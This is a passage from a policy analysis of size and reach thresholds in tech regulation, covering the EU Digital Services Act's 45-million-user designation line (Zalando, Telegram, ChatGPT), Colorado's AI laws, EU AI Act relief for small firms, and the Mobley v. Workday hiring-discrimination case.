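The threshold of 45 million users is about a tenth of the EU's population. The Commission must adjust it if the population changes by 5% (about 22 million people) from its 2020 level. The European Commission's *On the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), a review the Act required, reports that the population had risen by only 2.7 million and concludes that the threshold was well calibrated. By then, the Commission had designated more services than it forecast when it proposed the law.

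The line is far above the ones China has set for companion chatbots. Only Germany, France, Italy and Spain have more than 45 million inhabitants, so a service used by everyone in one of the other 23 member states and nobody elsewhere would stay below the line. Such a service could dominate a country's public debate and still have only the ordinary platform duties.

Article 33 also applies the 45 million threshold to each service separately. Google has five designated services and Meta has three, but a company with three platforms of 30 million users each would have none. However, the Act counts affiliated companies together to determine whether a firm is small.

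### Who counts as a monthly active user

Article 3 of the Act defines an active recipient of a platform as someone who asks it to host information or is exposed to information it hosts. An active recipient of a search engine is someone who submits a query and sees the results. Article 24 requires providers to publish, at least twice a year, their average monthly number of active recipients over the past six months. Under the text of Article 19, a small platform only has to provide its figure when a regulator asks, although the European Commission's *DSA* page describes the duty as applying regardless of size.

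The Act lets the Commission adopt a binding method for counting users. In 2026, when Garot reviewed the case law in *On the importance of "average monthly active recipients" (AMAR)*, the Commission had issued only guidance. Until it adopts a method, the rules for counting come from a recital in the Act's preamble and a judgment on the online shop Zalando.

According to Garot, a platform must count people who saw its content even if they never registered, bought nothing, refused cookies or used the app instead of the website. It should remove bots where it can, avoid counting the same person twice, and ignore accidental visits. Companies also set a minimum length for a visit to count. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court issues judgments on the Digital Services Act* reports that the minimum varies between 3 and 45 seconds, and that Zalando chose 10 seconds.

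One visit a month can therefore make someone an active user, which is a far broader definition than the one Röttger and colleagues proposed for AI models.

Some of these rules conflict. Someone who reads a site on both a phone and a laptop is counted as two people unless the company tracks them across devices, and the Act doesn't allow it to track people just to improve the count. The General Court tolerated overcounting because designation depends only on whether a service is above the threshold, so reporting 90 million users instead of 80 million makes no difference. Undercounting could let a service escape designation, and the court held that this would defeat the purpose of the law.

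That reasoning is sound for services far above the line but weaker for those close to it. The business network LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits by people who were not logged in. One person can make several visits, so the second figure is not a count of people. Counting only logged-in users, LinkedIn clears the threshold by about 200,000. The pornography site XNXX reports 45 million and the gaming platform Roblox 46.6 million. For services like these, the choice between a 3-second and a 45-second minimum could determine whether they meet the threshold.

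### Zalando: 30 million users or 83 million

Zalando is a German company that sells clothes from its own stock and lets other sellers offer theirs on the same website through its Partner Programme. The site is a platform only because of the partner sales, where Zalando stores information provided by other sellers. When the Commission designated Zalando in April 2023, it counted all of the site's visitors, more than 83 million a month. Zalando argued that it should have counted only about 30 million.

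According to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), Zalando estimated the partner sellers' audience from the value of the goods they sold, which gave about 31 million people, or 37% of 83 million. If 100 people scroll through a page that mixes Zalando's shoes with a partner's, and 37% of what they spend goes to the partner, this method would count 37 people, although all 100 saw the partner's shoes. Under the Act, people count if they were exposed to the information, even if they bought nothing.

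On 3 September 2025, the General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge to its designation. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), Zalando and its partners sold some of the same products. Each of these products had a single page, and customers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen partner content, so the Commission could treat all 83 million as having seen it.

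The court did not find that 83 million people had actually looked at partner goods, and the true figure could be lower, possibly even under 45 million. When nobody knows the figure, the judgment resolves the doubt against the company. That seems reasonable, because the company built the website and holds the visit records. A&L Goodbody notes that Zalando could still count only the people exposed to partner goods if it found a reliable way to do so.

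This gives a shop a reason to move partner goods into their own section of its website. It could then count only that section's visitors, and might fall below the threshold without losing a customer. This resembles entity splitting, except that only the website changes. Customers might also benefit from knowing earlier whom they are buying from. Zalando now reports 74.5 million users for its retail side and 26.8 million for third-party content. The Commission still listed it as very large on 6 November 2026, and it publishes companies' figures without endorsing their methods.

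Zalando also argued that the rule was too vague, because each platform can choose its own counting method, and that the number of users is a poor measure of danger. The court held that a flexible rule can still be clear enough, and that a competitor's bad count is a failure to comply, not a flaw in the Act. On danger, it observed that a marketplace can bring unsafe or illegal products to a large part of the population. Garot reads one passage as accepting that some kinds of platform may be riskier than others. But the court only asked whether the user count was manifestly inappropriate, which is an easy test to pass. The ruling therefore establishes that the EU may use this trigger, but not that it is the best one available.

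Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, in case C-724/25 P. MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026) summarises the six grounds of appeal, which include claims that the judges wrongly presumed exposure and reversed the burden of proof. The case was still open when Garot wrote.

### Why a fee needs a better count

The Commission also uses monthly active users to set the yearly supervisory fee, dividing its costs among the designated services in proportion to their user numbers. It doubted that the companies' own figures were comparable, because they had used different methods and sources and some kept theirs confidential. For the 2023 fees, it took estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, applied one method to every service and attached a description of that method to each bill.

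TikTok and Meta sued the Commission over their fees. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission*, TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures that companies reported, or asked for better ones. The EU General Court rejected this argument on 10 September 2025. It held that the Commission was entitled to use a common method and outside data because a fee depends on each service's size relative to the others.

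Suppose two services with 50 million and 150 million users share a bill of €20 million in proportion to their user numbers. The smaller one owes €5 million. If it mistakenly reports 100 million users, it pays €8 million, and the larger one saves €3 million. The same mistake wouldn't change either service's designation, because both would still be above 45 million. Replacing a threshold with a charge that rises with each user therefore has a practical drawback, because a count that is accurate enough for the threshold can be too rough for the charge.

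The Commission still lost, on procedural grounds. The court held that the counting method is an essential part of the fee, so it belongs in a delegated act, a type of secondary law. The Commission must consult national experts on such an act, and the European Parliament and the member states' governments can object to it. The court also held that the number of active users must mean the same thing throughout the Digital Services Act. It annulled the fee decisions but kept them in force until the Commission replaces them, for at most 12 months after the judgment becomes final.

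Garot concludes that the Commission must now adopt a single method for publishing, designation and fees. She credits the legal scholar Martin Husovec with noting the irony that the Commission's original proposal required it to adopt one, while the final law made this optional. A binding method would help settle disputes like Zalando's. The Commission appealed instead, as MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026) reports. The 12 months don't begin while the appeals are open.

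The number of users triggers the fee, but the size of the firm limits it, because Article 43 caps the fee at 0.05% of the provider's worldwide net income. The Star's *Meta, TikTok win challenge against EU tech fees, forcing regulators to recalculate* (2025) reports Meta's complaint that loss-making companies pay nothing, even if they have many users, and leave the others to pay more.

### Telegram's missing number

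The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million users in the EU for the six months to February 2024, about 9% below the 45 million threshold. When its next figure was due that August, it published no number and said only that it had "significantly fewer than 45 million". The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house scientific service, began a technical investigation into Telegram's true numbers. Engadget's *EU officials believe Telegram lied about user numbers to skirt regulation*, drawing on the Financial Times, reported that officials expected the investigation to show more than 45 million users and considered the missing number a breach in itself.

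Telegram replied that the Act counts only some of its features. Private messaging is not an online platform, so people who use Telegram only to write to relatives don't count, though readers of its public channels may. Telegram's chief executive, Pavel Durov, had said that its users outside China were spread roughly in proportion to population. The EU has about 450 million of the 6.7 billion people outside China, so with just under a billion users in all, Telegram would have had around 65 million in the EU. Both sides could therefore be right if well over 45 million people in the EU used the app but fewer than 45 million used the parts that count.

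Nobody has established that Telegram under-reported its user numbers. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (2025), the commissioner responsible for digital policy told the European Parliament that Telegram was not designated and that the Belgian regulator supervised it, but she did not mention any outcome of the investigation. Telegram's *User guidance for the EU Digital Services Act* repeats the phrase "significantly fewer" for February 2026, again without a number, and the service was still not on the Commission's list that November.

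Like Telegram, Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, withholds its exact user count, describing it for the second half of 2025 only as "well below 45 million". Because services below 45 million can publish a phrase instead of a number, researchers lack the data they need to look for bunching. In France, they had every firm's declared headcount.

Article 33 lets the Commission rely on any information available to it, so it can work around a doubtful count. Its list marks Pornhub's figure, "above 45" million, as one it determined itself. This puts it in a better position than Spain's statistics office was in when town halls first began to pad their registers. But an outside estimate of Telegram's app traffic won't easily separate channel readers from people sending private messages, so the Commission probably needs Telegram's own records.

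Some companies near the threshold do report user numbers above it. Roblox declared 46.6 million users and the discussion site Reddit 57.2 million, and the Commission designated both on those figures in August 2026.

### ChatGPT and services that do several things

The question of which features count also arose with Meta's WhatsApp. Most people use it for private messages, which the Act excludes from its definition of a platform. But organisations and celebrities also broadcast to large audiences through its Channels feature, which averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025. The Commission designated WhatsApp in January 2026. *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (European Commission, 2026) calls it a "hybrid service" whose private messaging stays outside the rules.

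OpenAI's ChatGPT was a harder case. It mostly answers users' questions with text written by a model, and it doesn't obviously host other people's posts or list web pages. But it can also search the web, so OpenAI has published a user count for that function. The count rose by 32%, from 120.4 million a month in the six months to September 2025 to 159.1 million in the six months to March 2026.

The Commission spent most of a year deciding whether this made ChatGPT a search engine. The Act defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites". Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued that this definition should cover a service that writes its own answer instead of returning a list of links. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* quotes a Commission source who said ChatGPT resembles a search engine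 because it can send people to a website when they ask.

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. It also called ChatGPT a hybrid service, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026).

It is unclear whether the designation covers ChatGPT's main chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the 159.1 million are only some of ChatGPT's users in the EU, because many conversations never involve a web search. The Commission could leave the chat function out, as it did with WhatsApp's private messages. But Article 34 requires a provider to assess the risks of its service and "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case that the chat function is one. Even if that argument fails, they expect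 the assessment to cover how the model selects and ranks its sources.

If a teenager in distress confides in ChatGPT and the model answers without searching, the conversation may fall outside the search function that triggered the duties. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess the risk of a misleading search result but not the risk of that conversation.

The result also depends on how a company packages its chatbot. Grok comes under the rules because it is built into the social network X, which the Commission designated in 2023. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation that covers Grok. The Commission's source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT would have been a different case if it had been part of a social network. A separate chatbot that doesn't search the web might meet neither definition, even with 100 million users. In its 2025 review the Commission wrote that AI systems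 will owe the strictest duties if they fit one of the two definitions and reach the threshold. So the number of people a service reaches matters only if the service fits one of these definitions, which were written before chatbots were common.

### From crossing the line to owing the duties

Before the added duties apply, a service must average at least 45 million users over six months and publish the figure. The Commission then decides whether to designate the service, and the duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

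| Service | Users reported | Commission designates | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shein, a fashion marketplace | 108 million, in February 2024 | 26 April 2024 | About late August 2024 |
| WhatsApp Channels | 51.7 million, for January to June 2025 | 26 January 2026 | Mid-May 2026 |
| ChatGPT's search function | 120.4 million, for April to September 2025 | 31 August 2026 | January 2027 |

The duties will reach ChatGPT at least 15 months after its search function passed the threshold of 45 million users. Most of that time was spent on how to classify ChatGPT legally. The Commission needed only about two months for Shein, whose marketplace had opened in the EU in June 2023, and it cites that case as proof that the process is fast.

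Part of the delay would remain even if nobody disputed anything. A new service that gained 15 million users a month would average 52.5 million over its first six months, but it would already have 90 million by the time it could calculate that average. If growth continued at that pace, with two months for the decision and four for the company to prepare, it would have 180 million users when the duties began. An ordinary shop or social network seldom grows so quickly, but an AI product might.

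Users still have some protection during the gap. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission and OpenAI have treated ChatGPT as subject to the Act's general duties for search engines since 2024. The delay postpones the risk assessment, the audit and researchers' access to data.

Under Article 33, the Commission must end a designation when the service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year. By November 2026, only the adult video site Stripchat had lost its designation this way. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, and the duties that came with designation stopped four months later. The Commission also opened proceedings against Stripchat on 27 May 2025 and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

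A single six-month average above the line puts a service on the list, but the service must stay below it for a full year to come off. A service that hovers around 45 million users will therefore mostly stay on the list. By contrast, France's labour duties take five years to apply and less time to lift.

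## Colorado and the EU AI Act: relief for small firms in laws based on use

Duties under Colorado's AI laws and the EU's AI Act depend first on what people use a system for, whereas the heaviest duties under the Digital Services Act depend on how many people use a service. Software that helps an employer or a lender choose among applicants triggers duties even if it affects only a few people. The laws then lighten some of those duties for small firms.

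Laws based on use treat the hypothetical chatbot company and the hypothetical manufacturer differently. The chatbot suggests recipes and isn't used to decide who gets a job or a loan, so the company has few duties despite its five million users. The manufacturer has the duties even though its hiring tool scores only 40 applicants a year. A firm with 12 employees that buys the same hiring tool is a harder case.

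### Colorado's line at 50 employees

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, decisions about education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the system. They also had to tell people about the system beforehand, give reasons for a refusal, and let people correct wrong data and appeal.

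Three other duties probably made up most of the fixed compliance cost. A deployer had to run a programme to manage the risk of discrimination, assess each system's impact at least once a year, and publish a summary of its systems and their risks on its website.

The act lifted these three duties for deployers with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees, if they met some conditions:

- They did not train the system on their own data. It could keep learning, but only from other data.
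- They used it only for purposes that the developer had disclosed to them.
- If the developer had given them an impact assessment much like the one they were skipping, they made it available to consumers.

Suppose a firm with 30 employees trains a hiring tool on ten years of its own hiring records. If it hired few women in that time, the tool may learn to prefer men, and the developer's assessment, written before the training, won't cover this. A firm that uses the tool as sold adds less risk of its own. However, the last condition, as worded, required a small firm to pass on an assessment only if it had received one, so some tools might have had no assessment at all.

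One argument for the exemption is cost, and another is that small firms know too little about the tools they use. A shop with 20 employees can't look inside a hiring tool it rents, so its assessment would mostly repeat what the developer had told it. The argument against the exemption is that an applicant loses as much when a small employer wrongly rejects her as when a large one does. The act partly met this objection by requiring firms of every size to provide notice, reasons and an appeal. But an appeal corrects one decision, and discrimination often shows only in a pattern across many decisions, which the yearly assessment was meant to find.

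Exempting a firm that judges 12 people a year loses little, because it makes too few decisions to show a pattern. That reasoning supports an exemption based on the number of decisions, but the Colorado act based its exemption on the number of employees. A lender with 45 employees and a bought credit-scoring tool could have judged 100,000 people a year without having to assess the tool.

The conditions had to hold the whole time the firm used the system. A firm that hired its 50th full-time equivalent would have owed all three duties at once, without the years of delay that France now allows. It could have avoided them by giving up the tool and reading the applications itself, a choice that French firms facing a works council don't have. The threshold might therefore have affected the use of AI more than the size of firms.

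### The 2025 proposals

Colorado lawmakers tried to extend relief to larger firms before the 2024 act took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25-318* (2025) would have set a high worldwide employee limit for relief and lowered it each year, with a separate schedule for firms that used AI only to recruit external candidates. It also proposed relief for small developers, who had none under the act.

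| Year from 1 April | Most deployers: relief below | Deployers using AI only for hiring: relief below | Small developers: relief up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 500 employees | 500 employees | 10,000 decisions a year |
| 2028 | 250 employees | 500 employees | 5,000 decisions a year |
| 2029 | 100 employees | 250 employees | 2,500 decisions a year |
| 2030 | 100 employees | 15 employees | No relief |

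The bill's relief for most deployers would also have been broader in one respect, releasing them from offering corrections and appeals. But if one company in a group supplied or paid for the system, the bill would have counted the employees of the whole group.

The developers' relief combined firm size with reach. A developer would have qualified only if it had raised less than $10 million from outside investors, had less than $5 million in yearly revenue, had been trading for less than five years, and its customers had used its systems for no more than the stated number of decisions in the previous year. A start-up with three employees would have lost the relief if 200 employers each used its tool on 60 applicants, or 12,000 decisions in total. This is one of the few attempts to write both triggers into a single AI rule. It would have required developers to find out how often their customers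 used the product.

Another 2025 bill, the Colorado General Assembly's *A Bill for an Act Concerning artificial intelligence systems*, went further. It would have limited the law to decisions about employment and public safety, and exempted three groups from all of it, including the notices and appeals:

- businesses with fewer than 250 employees
- businesses with less than $5 million in revenue in the previous calendar year
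- local governments with fewer than 100,000 residents

A business needed to meet only one of the two tests to be exempt, so a recruitment agency with 240 employees could have screened a million applicants a year and earned hundreds of millions of dollars without having any duties under the bill. The threshold for local governments is a rough measure of affected population, since a town's public safety decisions mostly affect its residents. Only about a dozen Colorado cities have more than 100,000 residents, so the bill would have let most towns use such systems without telling anyone.

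Neither bill became law.

### The 2026 act has no size exemption

Colorado eventually replaced the whole law. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026), a working group published a proposal on 17 March 2026, the new bill appeared on 1 May, and the House passed it on 9 May. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

The 2024 act was due to start on 30 June, delayed from February. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement of that act on 27 April while a legal challenge was pending. The governor signed the replacement before the start date, so there is no data on how firms would have responded to the 50-employee line, including whether they would have stopped hiring at 49.

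The new act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI might delay it. The signed text, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not keep an exemption for small businesses, although some summaries say it does. It defines a deployer as any person doing business in Colorado that deploys a covered system, and it sets no minimum for employees, revenue or decisions. National Law Review (2026) reads it the same way.

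The exemptions in Colorado's law are based on sector. They cover insurers that already follow the state's rules on algorithms, medical devices under federal oversight, and health-care organisations subject to federal privacy law, except when those organisations are hiring.

The table compares what deployers would have owed under the 2024 act with what they owe under the new one.

| Duty | 2024 act, 50 or more employees | 2024 act, exempt small firm | 2026 act, any size |
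|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Yes | Yes | No, but anti-discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No | No |
| Summary on website | Yes | No | No |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a refusal | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
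| Chance to correct data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human review of a refusal | If technically feasible | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Report of discrimination to the attorney general | Yes | Yes | No |
| Records kept for three years | Yes | No | Yes |

Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026) notes that the new act drops the risk programme and the impact assessment for everyone. The exemption had lifted both of these duties and a third, the website summary, which is also gone. In most respects, large deployers now owe less than an exempt small firm would have owed under the 2024 act.

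Most of the remaining duties grow with the number of people a firm refuses. A shop that turns down 12 applicants writes 12 explanations, and a bank that turns down 50,000 borrowers writes 50,000. Because little fixed cost remains, small firms have less need for a size exemption, and obligations don't jump at 50 employees or at any other size. The only significant addition for a small firm is keeping records.

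The rule on human review also adjusts to the size of the firm without setting a threshold, because what is commercially reasonable for a bank may be unreasonable for a shop with three employees. The disadvantage is that neither can look up what counts as reasonable for it, although the attorney general may clarify this in rules.

In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's sponsors argued that it protects consumers without being onerous for businesses. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB26-189* (2026), a record of the Senate hearing on 5 May, lists both the ACLU of Colorado, a civil liberties group, and the Colorado Technology Association as supporters. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce and Consumer Reports both wanted changes. An industry group could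 probably accept a law without a size exemption because the expensive duties had been removed. Consumers lost a protection, because the act does not require deployers of any size to check their systems for discrimination.

A threshold can also limit a regulator's workload, a benefit Colorado has given up. Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure duties and consumer rights. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee. The law covers anyone in Colorado who uses such a system to choose tenants or staff, so the office will have to pick its cases, and small firms may see little enforcement.

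### How the EU lightens the load

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Before selling such a system, a provider of any size must manage its risks, check the training data, document how it works, run a quality management system and show in a conformity assessment that the product meets the rules. The Act's rules for general-purpose models work differently.

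The EU AI Act makes compliance easier for small firms. Its 2024 version let small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) document their systems on a shorter form, gave them priority in regulatory sandboxes, which are testing schemes supervised by the authorities, and set lower maximum fines for them. The smallest firms could also use a simplified quality management system.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July, extends some of this relief to "small mid-caps", the next size up. It takes its definitions of firm size from two Commission recommendations, of 2003 and 2025. To qualify, a firm must be within the staff limit and at least one of the two financial limits.

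| Type of firm | Staff | Yearly turnover | Balance-sheet total | Short documentation form | Simplified quality management |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microenterprise | Under 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million | Yes | Yes |
| Other SME | Under 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million | Yes | Yes, new in 2026 |
| Small mid-cap | Under 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million | Yes, new in 2026 | Not mentioned |

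The short form is a simplified version of the full documentation that covers the same subjects, and the bodies that assess high-risk systems must accept it. Small mid-caps also get priority in the sandbox that the Commission's AI Office may set up. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) stresses that the underlying obligations, including risk management and conformity assessment, have not changed.

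The amended EU AI Act requires a provider's quality management effort to be proportionate to its size, particularly for SMEs and small mid-caps, but every provider must still be rigorous enough for its system to comply. A job applicant should therefore get the same protection whether a firm of 30 or 3,000 people built the tool that scores her. Colorado's 2024 exemption, by contrast, removed some checks entirely for people judged by small firms.

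### Moving the cliff from 250 to 750 employees

The argument for the extension is that an SME that outgrows the limits suddenly faces the rules for large companies. According to the amendment's preamble, small mid-caps tend to grow faster and innovate more than SMEs but have similar trouble with paperwork, and the law should smooth the transition from SME to small mid-cap. The trade group ACT had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies, and its *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026) welcomes the amendment as addressing several of its members' concerns.

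A firm that grows past 250 employees now keeps most of its relief, but it still loses that relief abruptly if it grows past 750. For breaking most of the high-risk duties, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover. A large firm faces the higher of the two and an SME the lower. An SME with a turnover of €50 million therefore risks up to €1.5 million, while a slightly larger firm without relief risks up to €15 million.

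The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the amendment, included special treatment for small mid-caps in penalties and documentation. If small mid-caps get the SME rule, a firm with a turnover of €150 million faces a maximum fine of €4.5 million, which rises to €15 million, a little more than three times as much, when the firm leaves the category. The increase gets smaller as the turnover limit for the category rises, and it would disappear at €500 million, where 3% of turnover equals €15 million. Most firms will never pay these maximum fines.

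Raising the threshold from 250 to 750 employees should also leave fewer firms near it. If European firm sizes follow the French pattern, with a slope of 1.8, there are about seven times as many firms with 250 employees as with 750 (3^1.8 ≈ 7.2). A firm with 750 employees can also spread a fixed compliance cost over three times as many workers. The jump in obligations at 750 is therefore probably less harmful than the old one at 250, though a growing firm still seems to lose the simplified quality management at 250.

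The Commission had little evidence on any of this. It estimated that the whole package would save €297 million to €433 million, but it did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and left no policy options it could meaningfully compare, though one obvious option was relief that shrinks gradually as a firm grows. Evidence from firms' behaviour will take years to arrive, because the amendment also postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest.

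The EU AI Act of 2024 also required all providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. According to the amendment's preamble, this burdened smaller enterprises in particular, but the amendment relaxed the duty for firms of every size. They must now only take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. Like Colorado's 2026 act, the amendment avoids a size threshold by requiring less of large firms too.

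### Reach as a reason to regulate a use

The number of people affected matters in another part of the AI Act, Article 7, which lets the Commission add new uses to the main high-risk list. A new use must fall within one of the list's eight areas, such as employment, education or law enforcement, and be at least as risky as the uses already there.

To judge that risk, the Commission weighs how widely people use or are likely to use such systems, how severe the harm could be and how many people it could affect. It also considers whether the harm would fall mainly on one group, whether people can avoid the system's decision, and whether that decision can be undone. The Act sets no number for any of these criteria.

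Software that scores tenants for private landlords is a possible addition to the EU's list of high-risk uses. Colorado's laws cover it, but the EU list covers it only where it rates people's creditworthiness. If the Commission found that such software was shutting many people out of housing, it could argue that renting a home falls under essential services, an area already on the list, and add this use. Every provider of tenant-scoring software would then have to meet the high-risk duties, including one with three landlords as customers.

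Under the EU AI Act, the Commission assesses reach once for a whole category of use, regardless of how many people any one firm reaches. A firm therefore gains nothing by splitting, turning customers away or manipulating its user count. The Commission can rely on estimates and can act on likely use before a system has spread.

Laws based on use impose the same duties on a provider with very few customers as on one with millions, and the relief for small firms is meant to address this weakness. The Commission also can't list a product outside the eight areas, even a harmful and widely used one, unless the European Parliament and the member states' governments change the law.

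## Hiring software: one vendor and many employers

Suppose 5,000 employers each screen 200 job applicants a year with the same product. Together they screen up to a million people, or fewer if some apply to several of the employers. A duty that applied only to employers with at least 1,000 applicants a year would cover none of those people, but a duty on vendors whose products screen at least 100,000 would cover them all. Combining the counts of firms with a common owner wouldn't change the employers' counts, because these employers share a vendor, not an owner.

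Counting by employer can also hide the harm. Suppose each employer has 100 applicants under 40 and 100 who are older, and the tool recommends 50% of the younger ones and 40% of the older ones. If the tool treated both groups alike, chance would still produce a gap at least that wide about one time in six, so an employer could conclude very little from its own records. Across a million applicants, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 0.2 percentage points, so a 10-point gap would be obvious to anyone holding all the records.

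### Mobley v. Workday

In a lawsuit that began in February 2023, job applicants are trying to hold the supplier responsible. Workday, an American company, sells personnel software that many employers use to receive and sort applications. Derek Mobley alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and been rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, and he claims the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

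The federal laws Mobley relies on cover employers with at least 15 employees, or 20 for age discrimination, and "any agent" of such an employer. Workday argued that a software vendor is neither an employer nor an agent. According to Proskauer's *Job Applicant's Algorithmic Bias Discrimination Lawsuit Survives Motion to Dismiss*, the court dismissed the first complaint in January 2024, and Mobley filed again a month later, arguing that Workday acts as the employers' agent.

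Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California accepted that argument in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She reasoned that employers can't escape the law by handing their hiring to someone else, and that whoever takes over rejecting applicants can be liable too, whether they do it by hand or with software. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and drop everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker would not be an agent, because its program takes no part in the choice. Workday's tools, as Mobley describes them, do take part, by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

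Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical. A vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer agreed that an employer would have to know to be liable for intentional discrimination, so if the vendor couldn't be liable either, nobody would be.

Judge Lin dismissed three other parts of the case. She found that Workday isn't an employment agency, because it screens people who have already found the job and doesn't find candidates for employers. She also found that Mobley hadn't alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. He had claimed that Workday helped employers break California's discrimination law, but he hadn't alleged that any particular employer discriminated or that Workday knew of it. Lin let him revise that claim. That left the claim of disparate impact,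 which means that a practice puts one group at a disadvantage whether or not anyone intended it.

Under this reasoning, the employer's headcount matters, not the vendor's. A vendor with five staff could be liable as the agent of a large bank. A vendor that serves 5,000 shops with ten employees each would apparently fall outside these laws, however many applicants it screens, because none of its customers is a covered employer.

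The order also shows why a pattern may be visible only across employers, since one rejection proves little. Because Workday was the common factor in Mobley's 100 rejections, Lin compared them to 100 qualified applicants with his characteristics all being rejected by a single employer. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she was deciding only whether they would amount to a case.

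### How many applicants the case covers

In May 2025, Judge Lin of the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group (*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*, 2025). The group covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since September 2020 and whom its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

Workday objected that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so a notice could invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the estimate ignored the limits on who could join, and that widespread discrimination, if it had occurred, would be no reason to withhold notice.

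The 1.1 billion is Workday's own figure, and it is a poor measure of the AI's reach. It counts applications rather than people, and some of the plaintiffs say they sent hundreds each. It also includes rejections in which AI played no part, because each employer chooses whether to turn on the AI features.

More than 15,000 people have joined the group. In March 2026 Lin held that the federal age law protects applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* The plaintiffs asked in September to represent wider classes of applicants, alleging discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

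Workday opposed the request on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings, which argue that employers make all the decisions, that the three features at issue came from two companies and were trained on different data, and that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000. A hearing on both motions is set for 9 March 2027.

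The filings also compare 112 employers that had switched on one of the features with nearly 500 that had not. The plaintiffs had applied to both groups, and Workday notes that the plaintiffs report the same result from each, either rejection or silence. This is weak evidence, because most applications fail everywhere. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants advance in each group, but Workday says the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages.

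If those employers are typical and receive similar numbers of applications, only about 18% of applications through Workday involve one of these features, so counting every application would overstate the AI's reach more than fivefold.

No court has ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates. Lin's rulings so far decide only which claims may go forward and who may join. Federal agencies are unlikely to investigate this themselves, because an April 2025 executive order, described in Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, directed them to stop using disparate impact when they enforce civil rights law.

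### The same people rejected everywhere

The lawsuit concerns groups, but a shared tool could also shut out individuals from any group. Suppose five employers each reject 60% of applicants. If their decisions were independent, about 8% of people who applied to all five would be rejected everywhere (0.6⁵). If the five used one tool with the same cutoff for similar jobs, the figure could approach 60%. Each employer would reject as many people as before, so no employer could see the change in its own records.

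Bommasani and co-authors (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term "outcome homogenisation" for cases where different decision-makers reject the same people. They proposed that sharing components, such as a model or its training data, makes this more likely, and tested the idea on datasets used in research on algorithmic fairness. Sharing training data reliably increased homogenisation. The effect was generally larger for individuals than for groups, so an audit that only compares men with women, or one race with another, could miss much of it. Results were mixed when decision-makers adapted the same large general-purpose model, and depended heavily on how they adapted it. These benchmark tests don't establish how often real employers reject the same people.

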